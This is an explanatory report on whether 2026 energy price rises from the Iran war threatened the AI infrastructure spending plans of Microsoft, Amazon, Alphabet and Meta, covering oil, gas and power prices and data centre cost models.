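# Energy price risk to Big Tech's 2026 AI infrastructure plans

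## The March 2026 warning and the spending plans it concerned

For a company that runs data centres, energy price risk is the chance that higher oil, gas or electricity prices will raise its costs or weaken its customers. The risk grew in 2026, when a few American technology companies were spending record sums on artificial intelligence (AI) while a war pushed up the price of fuel. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest sites now under construction for AI will each use about as much electricity as a city. The companies that run the largest data centres are called hyperscalers, and the four relevant here are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook). Meta's main business is advertising rather than cloud computing, but it builds on the same scale as the others.

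### The interview in Tokyo

In an interview in Tokyo on 30 March 2026, Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, told Reuters that persistently high oil prices could force the four companies to revise their spending in the first and second quarters. She warned that this would lead to a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets". The companies' plans for 2026, which they made before the Iran war, called for about $635 billion of spending on AI infrastructure such as chips and data centres, compared with $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019, according to S&P Global figures reported in *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026). When Reuters published the interview on 31 March, the companies had not yet signalled any cutbacks.

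The oil price, the forced revisions and the timing are Swift's paraphrase of Otto. In the looser sentence he quotes directly, she says that "if the capex numbers get pulled back" and "if in fact energy prices are not reflected in earnings", then "that could be a catalyst". Swift reports no probability, no oil price at which the trouble would start, and no size for the spending cut or the market fall. Otto also had a broader worry about economic growth. She said a 30% jump in energy prices would hurt both consumers and companies. She also passed on a warning from oil executives at CERAWeek, an energy conference in Houston the week before, that oil prices did not yet fully reflect the risks to supply.

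Her job helps to explain the form of the warning. *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) explains that Visible Alpha, a part of S&P Global Market Intelligence, takes its forecasts directly from the spreadsheet models of sell-side analysts, who publish research on listed companies for banks and brokers. The average of those forecasts is the consensus estimate. Someone who works with such figures every day looks for gaps between what investors expect and what companies then report. In a February article about Microsoft's falling shares, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), she said, "It's really about what's already priced into the stock". Her remark about energy follows the same logic, since a high oil price does most damage to shares if the forecasts behind them have left it out.

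### What the spending figure measures

The $635 billion is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings. A company charges this money against profit over the life of the asset. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet as giving servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years, and data centres seven to 40 years. On that basis, $6 billion of servers reduces profit by $1 billion a year for six years. Electricity is an operating cost, so a $1 billion power bill comes off profit in full in the year the company uses the power.

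The link between energy prices and the $635 billion in planned capex is therefore less direct than the warning suggests. Higher electricity prices do not by themselves change that figure. If anything, they could raise it, because some companies buy their own generating equipment where the local utility cannot supply them, and that equipment counts as capex. Expensive energy would reduce the total only if managers decided to build less because running costs, revenue or funding looked worse than before.

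The pressure would probably show first in free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. Higher power bills and more construction both reduce it. Meta (2026) reported $115.8 billion of operating cash for 2025. It spent $69.7 billion of this on property and equipment and $2.5 billion on the principal of finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. That left $43.6 billion, down from $52.1 billion in 2024, even though operating cash grew by more than a quarter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compares cash flow and capex at these four companies and Oracle, notes that free cash flow will reach zero or turn negative if capex keeps growing on trend. A company in that position has to draw on savings, borrow, or slow down, and an unexpected cost matters more to it than to a company with cash to spare.

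Companies plan data centres in megawatts, which measure how much power a site draws at a given moment. They pay for electricity in megawatt-hours, each of which is the energy a site drawing one megawatt uses in an hour. A 1,000-megawatt (one-gigawatt) site running at full load all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the capital cost of such a site at $25 billion to $30 billion, excluding the custom chips that some companies design for themselves.

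### The plans of January and February

The companies announced their plans as guidance, meaning their own published forecasts of spending or results. On 28 January, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Alphabet followed on 4 February with $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon a day later with about $200 billion. Amazon's figure covers more than AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it as investment "across Amazon", and Quartz (2026) quotes him listing robotics and satellites among the purposes. The Reuters headline therefore slightly overstates the total by calling the whole $635 billion AI spending, though AI accounts for most of it.

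These numbers surprised analysts, who had expected Alphabet to spend $120 billion in 2026. After the announcement, their average estimate rose to $179 billion, as Otto (2026) recorded in *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook*. CreditSights had forecast more than the consensus for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and all three still exceeded its estimates (*Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, 2026). Consensus estimates of capex tend to follow company guidance, so a cut would probably appear in the companies' announcements before it appeared in the analysts' average.

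Published totals for the four companies ranged from about $635 billion to $650 billion. Three of the four gave figures for the calendar year.

| Guidance for 2026, $ billion | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 175 | 180 | 185 |
| Meta | 115 | 125 | 135 |
| Three companies together | 490 | 505 | 520 |

The total varies by up to $30 billion depending on which ends of the ranges are used, and uncertainty about Microsoft's spending adds as much again. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so calendar 2026 spans two fiscal years, and Patience (2026), in *AI Capex 2026*, had to estimate the company's spending from its quarterly rate. Fitzgerald put it at $140 billion or more, and Richter, in *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*, at $145 billion to $150 billion. Adding $130 billion for Microsoft to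 the midpoints of the ranges gives $635 billion, while adding $145 billion gives $650 billion, the total in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Totals nearer $700 billion usually include Oracle.

Capex figures also differ because of finance leases. Meta counts its principal payments on these leases as capex, while Epoch AI counts only cash purchases of property and equipment. The lease payments added only $2.5 billion to Meta's 2025 figure, but they can matter more for a company that leases more of its equipment.

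S&P Global's own three numbers are harder to trace because Swift names no S&P publication. The firm's other totals for 2026 are close but don't match. In February, S&P Global's *Credit Risks of The Current AI Data Center Infrastructure Investment Boom* (2026) showed the hyperscalers on track to spend $625 billion, and in June S&P Global (2026) expected the four to spend about $640 billion. Its mid-March *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* gives $495 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and adding Meta's range brings the total to between $610 billion and $630 billion.

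S&P did publish the $383 billion figure for 2025, but Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*, gave it in January as the total for five companies, including Apple. If Reuters used the same number, it compared five companies in 2025 with four in 2026 and slightly understated the growth. Bloomberg counted $359 billion for the four in 2025, as cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The increase for 2026 is 66% on the Reuters figures and 81% on Bloomberg's. The $80 billion for 2019 rests on the Reuters article, but it looks about right, since S&P's March figures imply that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together spent a little over $80 billion in 2020. These discrepancies don't change the scale of the plans, but they do mean that a later total of, say, $645 billion would be weak evidence that the plans had changed.

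### The warning as a chain of four steps

Otto did not set her argument out formally, but her remarks fit together as a sequence in which each step depends on the one before:

1. Energy stays expensive.
2. Forecasts of company earnings do not yet reflect the expense.
3. The companies revise their spending plans downwards.
4. Share prices fall, across the market as a whole.

Data centres run on electricity, so the price of oil alone cannot show whether energy has stayed expensive for Big Tech. Months of high prices for Brent, the main international benchmark for crude, would support the claim as Swift words it. But if American gas and electricity prices barely moved in that time, the claim would hold for motorists and airlines and largely fail for Big Tech. Expensive oil could still hurt these companies through their customers or the cost of borrowing.

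Earnings forecasts are harder to assess because "reflected in earnings" could refer to the profits companies report or the profits analysts predict. The second reading fits Otto's work better. On that reading, the claim would gain support if companies missed the consensus and blamed energy, or if analysts cut their forecasts after the war began, citing energy. Results that beat the forecasts while fuel was expensive would count against it. The explanation matters because analysts cut forecasts for many reasons. By late February, before the warning, they had already cut their estimates of Amazon's 2026 operating profit by 2.4% as costs rose and margins narrowed outside its cloud business.

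The clearest confirmation of the warning would be a company lowering its spending guidance and attributing the cut to energy costs or to weaker demand caused by them. A cut made because equipment arrived late would be weak evidence. Higher guidance would be strong evidence against the warning, but guidance is in dollars, so if chips or generators become more expensive, a company can spend more and still build fewer megawatts than it had planned.

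The last link, from spending to share prices, is the most open to dispute. Otto seems to reason that belief in AI had driven stock markets to their highs, so cutbacks by the biggest spenders would weaken that belief. A broad fall in share prices soon after a cut in spending guidance would support her view, but a fall with no such cut, or one that followed a rise in interest rates, would need another explanation. There is also some evidence against her view. Richter wrote that investors were unenthusiastic about the February plans because they worried about the cash the companies were about to spend. They might therefore welcome a smaller plan, at least at the company that announces it, though chip and server makers would have more to lose.

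The warning's timing is also ambiguous. "The first and second quarters" can mean January to March and April to June, or the results companies report for those quarters, which come out from late April and late July. The second reading makes better sense, because companies usually update their guidance when they report results. The first quarter itself ended the day after Otto's interview, and no company had signalled a cut by then. On either reading, the forecast could be checked by early August.

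### What Otto wrote afterwards

Otto (2026) published *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* before each of those reporting seasons. The 24 April edition put the consensus for hyperscaler capex at $622 billion in 2026, up from $379 billion in 2025. The July edition gave $682 billion for 2026 and $878 billion for 2027. Both times, Otto asked whether the two companies would maintain their guidance, out of concern that spending would grow faster than revenue. Neither edition mentions energy.

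In her August update, she returned to energy but mostly considered how building data centres would affect energy and metal prices, rather than how energy prices would affect AI investment. She named the cost of power as a bottleneck for the wider use of AI, but that view predated the oil shock, since Otto (2026) had already written in January that power costs probably needed to fall significantly. She also judged in August that the largest companies' balance sheets still had room for more investment.

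Oil still cost about $95 a barrel in early December 2026, long after the two quarters Otto had named. By then the four companies had raised their combined guidance for the year to between $720 billion and $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count.

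## How the Iran war changed oil, gas and electricity prices

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, effectively closed the same day. Before the war, the strait carried about 20% of the world's oil supplies (MarineLink, *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast*, 2026) and about 20% of its liquefied natural gas, or LNG (Epoch AI, *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?*, 2026).

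In the United States, electricity prices follow natural gas prices far more closely than oil prices, and during 2026 the prices of oil and US natural gas diverged. In the warning, Otto treated oil prices and energy prices as much the same thing.

### Crude oil from January to December

Before the war, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected oil to be cheap in 2026. In the February edition of its monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the EIA reported that Brent crude averaged $67 a barrel in January and forecast an average of $58 for the full year.

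Once tankers could no longer leave the Gulf, producers there had to shut down wells. Seven Gulf countries had produced 25.2 million barrels a day in February. EIA estimated in July that the shutdowns cut this by 8.9 million barrels a day in March and 11.2 million in May. Pipelines that bypass the strait limited the loss of exports. In early April, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were still exporting more than five million barrels a day through them, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through the strait.

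The table gives monthly average spot prices, which are what buyers pay for physical cargoes available soon. All the figures come from EIA's outlooks, which give some as changes from another month.

| Month in 2026 | Brent spot average, $ a barrel | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| January | 67 | Last full month before the war |
| April | 117 | The United States and Iran agree a two-week ceasefire on 8 April |
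| May | 107 | Lost Gulf production reaches its peak |
| June | 85 | The two countries sign a memorandum on 18 June |
| July | 84 | The price starts the month below $70, then recovers |
| August | 91 | The United States renews its blockade of Iranian oil |
| September | 114 | Attacks halt flows through a Saudi pipeline |
| October | 124 | The monthly average reaches its high for the year |

The April ceasefire made little difference at first. Shipping had not meaningfully resumed a day later, and April was the most expensive month of the spring for oil. Prices fell more in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end the conflict and open the strait. On 1 July the spot price dropped below $70, close to its level when the war began. In its July edition, EIA said oil markets had adjusted better than it had expected. Asian countries had cut consumption, some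 Gulf producers had found other routes, exporters in the Americas had shipped more, and governments had released emergency stocks. EIA then forecast an average price of $70 for the fourth quarter.

That forecast soon looked far too low. EIA reported in September that Iran had attacked tankers in the strait, the United States had renewed its blockade of Iran's oil exports, and attacks on Saudi shipments through the Red Sea had cut exports from the port of Yanbu by about half in August. Attackers then hit Saudi Arabia's East-West pipeline, which had been carrying more than five million barrels a day of exports around the strait. The daily spot price reached $131 on 15 September. Saudi Arabia had partly restored the flow by 22 September, but the monthly average price still rose in October, to $124. That was the highest since July 2022 after adjusting for inflation, according to *EIA, petrol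 fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, an account of EIA's November edition by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

Oil was expensive in October even though the loss of Gulf output had shrunk to 2.5 million barrels a day, less than a quarter of its peak in May. The world had been using up its stocks for months, attacks on tankers continued, and a shortage of ships had raised the cost of transport. Refiners also wanted more crude to make diesel, which cost American drivers an average of $6.29 a gallon in September.

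News reports often quote oil futures instead of spot prices. A futures contract sets a price now for oil delivered in a later month, and the most quoted contract is the one with the nearest delivery date. Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 4.07% to Settle at $104.28* (2026) lists the highest closing price for the nearest contract in the year up to 8 October as $118.35, on 31 March, and the lowest as $59.96, on 7 January. Reuters published Otto's warning on 31 March, the day of the high.

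Spot prices rose further than futures in the autumn because buyers would pay extra for immediate delivery. Brent futures closed October at $117.64, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026), while the spot price averaged $124 over the month. Reports that oil peaked at $118 and at $131 can therefore both be accurate. In the same futures data, the summer lull ended after June, when futures closed at about $73. They then rose for four months in a row, gaining more in July than the $14 they gained in October.

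Prices dropped quickly in November. Brent traded at $92.61 a barrel on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Crude Rises in Later Snapshot as IEA Sees Fourth-Quarter Surplus* (2026). By then the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy security, projected that supply would exceed demand in the final quarter, although Gulf oil exports in October were still 26% below their pre-war level. Oil cost about $95 in early December, roughly 40% more than in January.

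### Oil's small share of US electricity

Very little of this reached American power stations directly. In its October edition, EIA forecast that natural gas would supply 40% of US electricity in 2026, nuclear power 18%, coal 16%, wind 11%, solar 8% and hydropower 6%. The remaining 1% would come from all other sources, including oil, wood, waste and geothermal energy, so oil's share is probably well below 1%.

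Power companies burn oil mainly on islands, in remote places and in emergencies because it costs much more than gas. A barrel of crude contains about 5.8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of energy, so oil at $95 a barrel costs about $16 per MMBtu, the unit Americans use to price gas. That is nearly five times the average price EIA expected for American gas in 2026. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, but these normally run for so few hours that even record diesel prices add little to the annual cost.

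### Gas prices in Europe, Asia and the United States

Natural gas influences electricity prices much more than oil does, and the war's effect on gas prices varied widely by region. Prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% by early April, as Epoch AI reported, because both depend on imported LNG. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get around 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets only 3%.

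LNG shipments through the strait increased after the June memorandum but remained well below their pre-war level, and the fighting had damaged export plants in the region, according to IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Such damage can keep gas scarce after a strait reopens. Oil and European gas prices rose again in September. Gas reached €84 per megawatt-hour (MWh) on 14 September, 161% more than a year earlier, based on figures in Trading Economics' *EU Natural Gas* (2026). In American units, that is about €25 per MMBtu.

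The U.S. benchmark price for natural gas, at the Henry Hub pipeline junction in Louisiana, fell after the war began. It averaged $3.62 per MMBtu in February, $3.04 in March and $2.77 in April, according to EIA's *Natural Gas Spot and Futures Prices (NYMEX)*.

According to Epoch AI, US gas prices reflected domestic conditions because the United States produces more gas than it consumes and its LNG export terminals were already running at capacity before the war. Overseas buyers could not get more American gas even by offering several times the US price, so producers had to sell the rest at home. Crude oil needs no liquefaction plant, so US oil prices stay close to world prices, and American motorists had no similar protection even though the country is a very large oil producer. EIA expected gasoline to average $3.91 a gallon in 2026, up from $3.10 in 2025.

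Full LNG export terminals could protect American gas users only until companies opened new ones, and several expansions were already under way. American LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026 because of higher capacity, according to EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026). EIA expected exports to average 17.6 billion cubic feet a day for the full year, up from 15.1 billion in 2025. If full terminals had been the only protection, the Henry Hub price should have risen as the new capacity opened.

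Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026) reported that Henry Hub, the US benchmark gas price, averaged $2.93 from June to August, 6% less than in the same months of 2025, even though exceptionally hot weather raised demand for air conditioning. In November, after a warm start to the month, EIA cut its Henry Hub forecast for the coming winter by 16%, to $2.87, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026).

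Rising production accounts for most of the difference. In May, EIA raised its forecasts of American gas output to 121.8 billion cubic feet a day in 2026 and 126.8 billion in 2027. It therefore expected output to grow by five billion in 2027, and LNG exports by only about one billion. Gas in storage was also above its five-year average. The Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, mainly an oil region where gas comes up with the crude, led the growth in output. Expensive oil may therefore have made American gas slightly cheaper by encouraging drilling, though EIA does not make that argument.

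American gas prices could still move closer to foreign prices if export capacity grew faster than production, because foreign buyers could then compete for a larger share of the gas. On 1 December, the Department of Energy allowed Cheniere Energy to export 15.45% more gas from its terminal in Texas (*Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG*, 2026). Neither the trade figures nor the price forecasts showed foreign demand having this effect by the end of 2026.

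Bad weather affected US natural gas prices more than the war did. Henry Hub averaged $7.72 in January, when a severe winter storm, Fern, hit several weeks before the fighting began. That month raises the annual average. EIA's October forecast of $3.48 for 2026 implies an average of about $3.04 from March to December, 14% below the 2025 average of $3.53.

### How the last power plant sets the price

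In most organised American power markets, generators offer electricity at a price for each hour, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. Every generator chosen then receives the price offered by the last plant needed, a system economists call marginal pricing. If that plant burns gas, a wind farm with no fuel costs receives the same price as the gas plant for that hour.

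Gas plants are often the last ones needed, as EIA noted in July, so the cost of their fuel has a strong effect on the price of all power. The calculation for a single plant is simple:

fuel cost per MWh = heat rate × gas price

The heat rate is the amount of fuel a plant burns to make one megawatt-hour of electricity. For a fairly efficient gas plant, it is about 7 MMBtu. The fuel for each megawatt-hour therefore costs 7 × $3 = $21 when gas is $3 per MMBtu, and 7 × $12 = $84 when gas is $12. The price the plant offers in the power market will be somewhat higher, because it must also cover maintenance and other running costs.

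An older plant might need 10 MMBtu, so its fuel would cost $30 or $120 at the same two gas prices. Grid operators turn to such plants when demand is very high, so a heatwave can raise electricity prices even when the gas price hasn't changed.

Gas prices in Europe and the United States had also moved far apart. By the same formula, fuel for the efficient plant would have cost about €170 per megawatt-hour at the European gas price of 14 September, but about $21 at the average American price that summer.

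Average power prices normally rise by a smaller percentage than gas prices, because gas plants do not set the price in every hour and fuel is only part of their costs. Suppose gas plants set the price half the time, at $25 ($21 for fuel and $4 for other running costs), and cheaper plants set it at $15 the rest of the time. The average price is then $20. If gas rises by 70%, from $3 to $5.10, the price when gas plants set it rises to about $40. The average rises to about $27, an increase of 37%, or roughly half the percentage increase in gas. If gas quadruples to $12, the average rises to about $52, a little over two and a half times its original level.

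These figures are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how often gas sets the price. Where a regulated utility charges customers its average cost, gas's share of total generation matters more. If gas prices rose by 70%, power costs in a country that makes 35% of its power from gas would rise by at most about 25%, since the other sources would cost the same as before. Epoch AI adds that in a severe gas shortage, market power prices can rise almost as much as gas prices, because gas plants then set the price in nearly every hour that matters.

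These changes affect businesses that buy electricity from a utility later and less strongly. Utilities usually revise their rates only periodically, and their customers' bills also cover power lines and other fixed costs.

### American power prices in 2026

In October, EIA forecast that wholesale electricity would average $52 per megawatt-hour nationally in 2026, 11% more than in 2025. It attributed the increase primarily to extreme weather, including winter storm Fern and a hotter summer than usual. In July, EIA still expected summer prices to be $4 lower than the year before, mainly because power plants were paying less for gas, though it warned that heatwaves could cause spikes.

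A rough calculation supports EIA's explanation. The implied heat rate, which is the power price divided by the gas price, rises from about 13 MMBtu per megawatt-hour in 2025 to about 15 in the 2026 forecast. If higher gas prices had caused the increase in power prices, the two would have risen together and this ratio would have changed much less. Annual averages can hide large variations, and many power plants pay local gas prices that differ from Henry Hub, especially during winter storms. Still, the figures are consistent with high demand raising electricity prices more than fuel did.

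The national average also hides wide regional differences. EIA said prices in most of the markets it tracks had been fairly stable, but it expected prices to fall 23% at the main trading hub in the Northwest and rise 41% in PJM. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

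Howland (2026) reported in August, in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, that the total cost of wholesale power in PJM had risen by 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026, according to the region's independent market monitor. Energy and capacity costs both contributed. Capacity payments go to plant owners for promising to be available when demand is highest, so they can rise because a region is short of power plants even if fuel is cheap. The monitor attributed 9% of the region's wholesale costs to data centres.

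Electricity prices in PJM are the best evidence that power became persistently expensive in a region important to the hyperscalers, but they are weak evidence that the war was responsible. Gas at Henry Hub was cheaper after the war began than before it, and electricity prices did not rise nearly as much in other American regions with access to the same world oil market.

### Whether energy stayed expensive for a US data centre

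Whether energy prices made the 30% jump that worried Otto depends on the kind of energy, as EIA's October figures show.

| Annual average | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude, $ a barrel | 69 | 96 | +39% |
| Gasoline, $ a gallon | 3.10 | 3.91 | +26% |
| Wholesale electricity, $ per MWh | 47 | 52 | +11% |
| Natural gas at Henry Hub, $ per MMBtu | 3.53 | 3.48 | −1% |

Oil prices were persistently high despite a dip in early summer. The monthly average never fell below $84 a barrel between April and October, and the oil executives whose worries Otto passed on in March were right that prices could go higher. But the dip did affect what companies could have expected. In early July, shortly before the four companies reported their second-quarter results, EIA was forecasting that Brent would fall to $65 in 2027. A manager who trusted that forecast had little reason to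 change plans for buildings that would run for decades.

EIA's gas forecasts give even less support to the warning. Between July and October, EIA raised its 2026 forecast for Brent crude from $82 to $96 but lowered its Henry Hub forecast for natural gas, the main fuel in American power stations, from $3.67 to $3.48.

Data centres in the United States therefore did not face the persistently expensive energy that the warning implied. Power prices did rise in some places, above all in PJM, but more because of weather and electricity demand than because of the strait's closure. Data centres in Europe, Japan and Taiwan were more exposed, because the gas that sets or strongly influences their power prices had become much more expensive and remained vulnerable to each new attack in the Gulf. The four companies also have sites there, so the first step in Otto's chain holds for part of their business,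 but not for their sites in the United States, where they were building most.

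## What dearer energy adds to the cost of an AI data centre

The war had little effect on American power prices. The effect of a larger rise on AI spending would have depended on electricity's share of a data centre's cost. For most AI data centres in the United States, that share is about a tenth or less, because the computing equipment is so expensive and companies replace it so soon. Higher energy prices do more harm in Europe and parts of Asia, and they threaten unbuilt projects far more than sites already running.

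### A one-gigawatt campus

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus, a group of data centres on one site, costs about $41 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that buys computing equipment, mostly racks of AI chips. Only about $2 billion pays for power works, such as substations and high-voltage connections, and the rest pays for buildings. The gigawatt is the site's total power draw, including cooling, so about 830 megawatts reach the computers. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a similar cost of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity.

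To compare this sum with an electricity bill, one has to spread it over the years the assets last. Suppose the equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, and the buildings and power works last 20. Suppose also that the site draws 80% of its maximum power on average and pays $60 per MWh. The annual costs are then:

- Electricity use: 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 80% = 7.0 million MWh
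- Electricity bill: 7.0 million MWh × $60 = $420 million
- Equipment: $27.3 billion ÷ 6 = $4.56 billion
- Buildings and power works: $13.7 billion ÷ 20 = $0.68 billion

Equipment and buildings cost about $5.2 billion a year, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour brings the total to about $5.7 billion. Electricity is about 7% of the total, so if its price doubled, the campus would cost about 7% more to own and run. Equipment and buildings cost about $750 for each megawatt-hour the campus uses.

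This calculation leaves out staff, repairs, taxes and the return that investors expect. Including them would reduce electricity's share. The share would be higher for a cheaper campus, and would be about 11% at S&P Global's March estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion, which excludes custom chips.

The other assumptions also matter, and the table changes one of them at a time.

| Case | Electricity, $ million a year | Equipment and buildings, $ billion a year | Electricity's share of total |
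|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 420 | 5.2 | 7% |
| Power at $83 per MWh | 580 | 5.2 | 10% |
| Power at $150 per MWh | 1,050 | 5.2 | 17% |
| Average use of 57% | 300 | 5.2 | 5% |
| Average use of 100% | 530 | 5.2 | 9% |
| Equipment lasts three years | 420 | 9.8 | 4% |
| Equipment lasts seven years | 420 | 4.6 | 8% |

The $60 price is low. Large industrial customers pay as little as that in Texas and Louisiana, according to the IEA, while industrial customers in the European Union pay $150 on average. The $83 price, an average for the American states where developers are building data centres, is probably the fairest single price for the United States. At that price, electricity is a tenth of the total cost.

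The Electric Power Research Institute, which the IEA cites, found that hyperscale sites drew an average of 75% of their grid capacity, close to the level in the worked example. Smaller co-location sites, which rent space to companies that bring their own computers, drew 57%. A half-idle campus uses less power but costs just as much to build, so electricity is a smaller share of the total cost.

Electricity's share reaches 22% if every assumption raises it at once (power at $150, full use and seven-year equipment) and falls to 3% at the opposite extremes. This range explains why published figures can look inconsistent. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, that a gigawatt site uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year. That is three times the bill in the worked example, and the whole difference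 comes from a price of $150 and a site that runs at full load all year.

### Counting the return to investors

A company that puts $41 billion into a campus gives up the return it could have earned on that money elsewhere. Epoch AI includes that return in its model of a typical site owned by an American hyperscaler. It multiplies the price of each asset by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price a company must earn each year to recover its money, with a return, by the end of the asset's life. The factor for servers and networks is 0.24, so a billion dollars of servers costs $240 million a year. Spreading the price evenly over six years, without a return, would give $167 million a year.

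On this basis, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch's gigawatt measures only the computing equipment, so the site can draw 1.14 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. But Epoch also assumes lower average use, at 71%, so the site uses about 7.1 million MWh a year, nearly the same as in the worked example.

Epoch uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $83 per MWh. It averaged EIA's 2024 industrial electricity prices by state, giving more weight to states with more data centre projects. At that price, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total annual cost. theCUBE Research also quotes this share from Epoch's model. The worked example reached 7% too, because its cheaper power lowered the share by roughly as much as leaving out investors' return raised it. Epoch's capital recovery factors would raise the annual cost of the $41 billion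 campus to about $8.3 billion before electricity. Power at $83 per MWh would then make up between 6% and 7% of the total.

The annual cost of an AI data centre depends much more on how long its equipment lasts before going out of date than on the price of power. In Epoch's model, the annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if chips and servers last only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. The shorter life adds $4.5 billion a year, more than seven times the site's whole electricity bill.

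### Why a running site keeps running

Once a data centre is built, the cost of its equipment no longer affects the decision to keep it running. In April, Epoch AI reported that an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, used about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rented for roughly $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year. The price of power would have to rise about fifteenfold before electricity cost as much as the chip earned in rent.

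In the worked example, electricity has to cost much more to justify closing a finished campus than to make building one unprofitable. Suppose the campus earns about $6.2 billion a year, 10% more than its full annual cost. A company that has not started building must expect to recover the $41 billion as well as pay for power, and its profit disappears once electricity reaches about $141 per MWh, a little over twice the original price. A company that has finished building cannot get most of the $41 billion back by closing the site. Leaving out the cost of staff and repairs, it does better to stay open until electricity reaches about $890 per MWh. Between those two prices, the owner would regret building the campus but would still run it.

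This protection weakens as chips age, because newer chips reduce their rental value while their electricity use stays the same. If an H100 rented for 50 cents an hour, the same power bill would take about a quarter of its income, so owners would switch off the oldest chips first in a severe energy shock. When servers reach the end of their lives at six years, the owner also has to consider the full cost again in deciding whether to replace them. A few months of expensive power would therefore not affect existing campuses, but several years of it could slow spending on them too.

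### How far power prices would have to rise

Epoch AI suggested in the same April article that an energy crunch that raised total costs by 10–20% "could be enough to kill some projects". The table shows how high electricity prices would have to go to raise the worked example's total costs by that much, from four starting prices.

| Location | Starting price, $ per MWh | Price that adds 10% to total cost | Price that adds 20% |
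|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Louisiana, low end | 60 | 141 | 222 |
| US states with data centre projects | 83 | 167 | 250 |
| Taiwan, industrial average | 110 | 196 | 282 |
| European Union, industrial average | 150 | 240 | 330 |

In the United States, power prices would have to at least double to add 10% to the cost of an AI data centre, and no increase in 2026 came close to that. EIA's forecast of an 11% rise in wholesale power prices would add less than 1% to the cost of the $60 campus. The 41% increase EIA expected in PJM would add about 3%, and only if the whole increase reached the data centre's bill.

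European power starts from a higher price, so a smaller percentage rise has the same effect. A 60% increase would add 10% to the total cost, and a 120% increase would add 20%. Including a return to investors at Epoch's rates raises the lower threshold from $240 to about $284.

European gas did become expensive enough to matter, at least briefly. On 14 September it cost about €15 per MMBtu more than a year earlier, which added about €106 per megawatt-hour to the fuel bill of an efficient gas plant burning 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. If gas plants set the power price in every hour and customers paid the full increase, a European campus would cost over 10% more at any recent exchange rate, but the increase would be less than 10% if gas set the price in only half the hours. It would also matter to a manager planning a data centre that opens in 2028 only if they expected such high gas prices to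 last.

A longer closure of the strait could have gone well beyond Epoch's lower threshold. Epoch cites an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas to $40 per MMBtu, almost four times its pre-war price. That would raise the fuel cost of an efficient plant by about $200 per MWh. Even if gas set the electricity price only half the time, the campus would cost about 11% more. European projects therefore faced a real danger in the spring, although it depended on the strait staying shut.

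Taiwan gets about a third of its electricity from gas, but its power prices would rise less if its utility charged customers its average cost rather than the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand. A 70% rise in gas prices would then raise power prices by no more than about 25%, and the cost of the campus by about 3%. Mainland China was even less exposed to gas prices because it burns very little gas for power.

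### Which companies would give up

Whether a 10% increase leads a company to cancel a project depends on how much profit it expected. Epoch points out that hyperscalers' cloud businesses have thinner margins than AI chip makers, and that some smaller and newer AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, reportedly have shaky finances. If a neocloud expects revenue only 5% above its costs, a 30% rise in electricity prices would eliminate that profit at the European price of $150. A hyperscaler with a 30% margin could absorb the same increase and would have much less reason to cancel.

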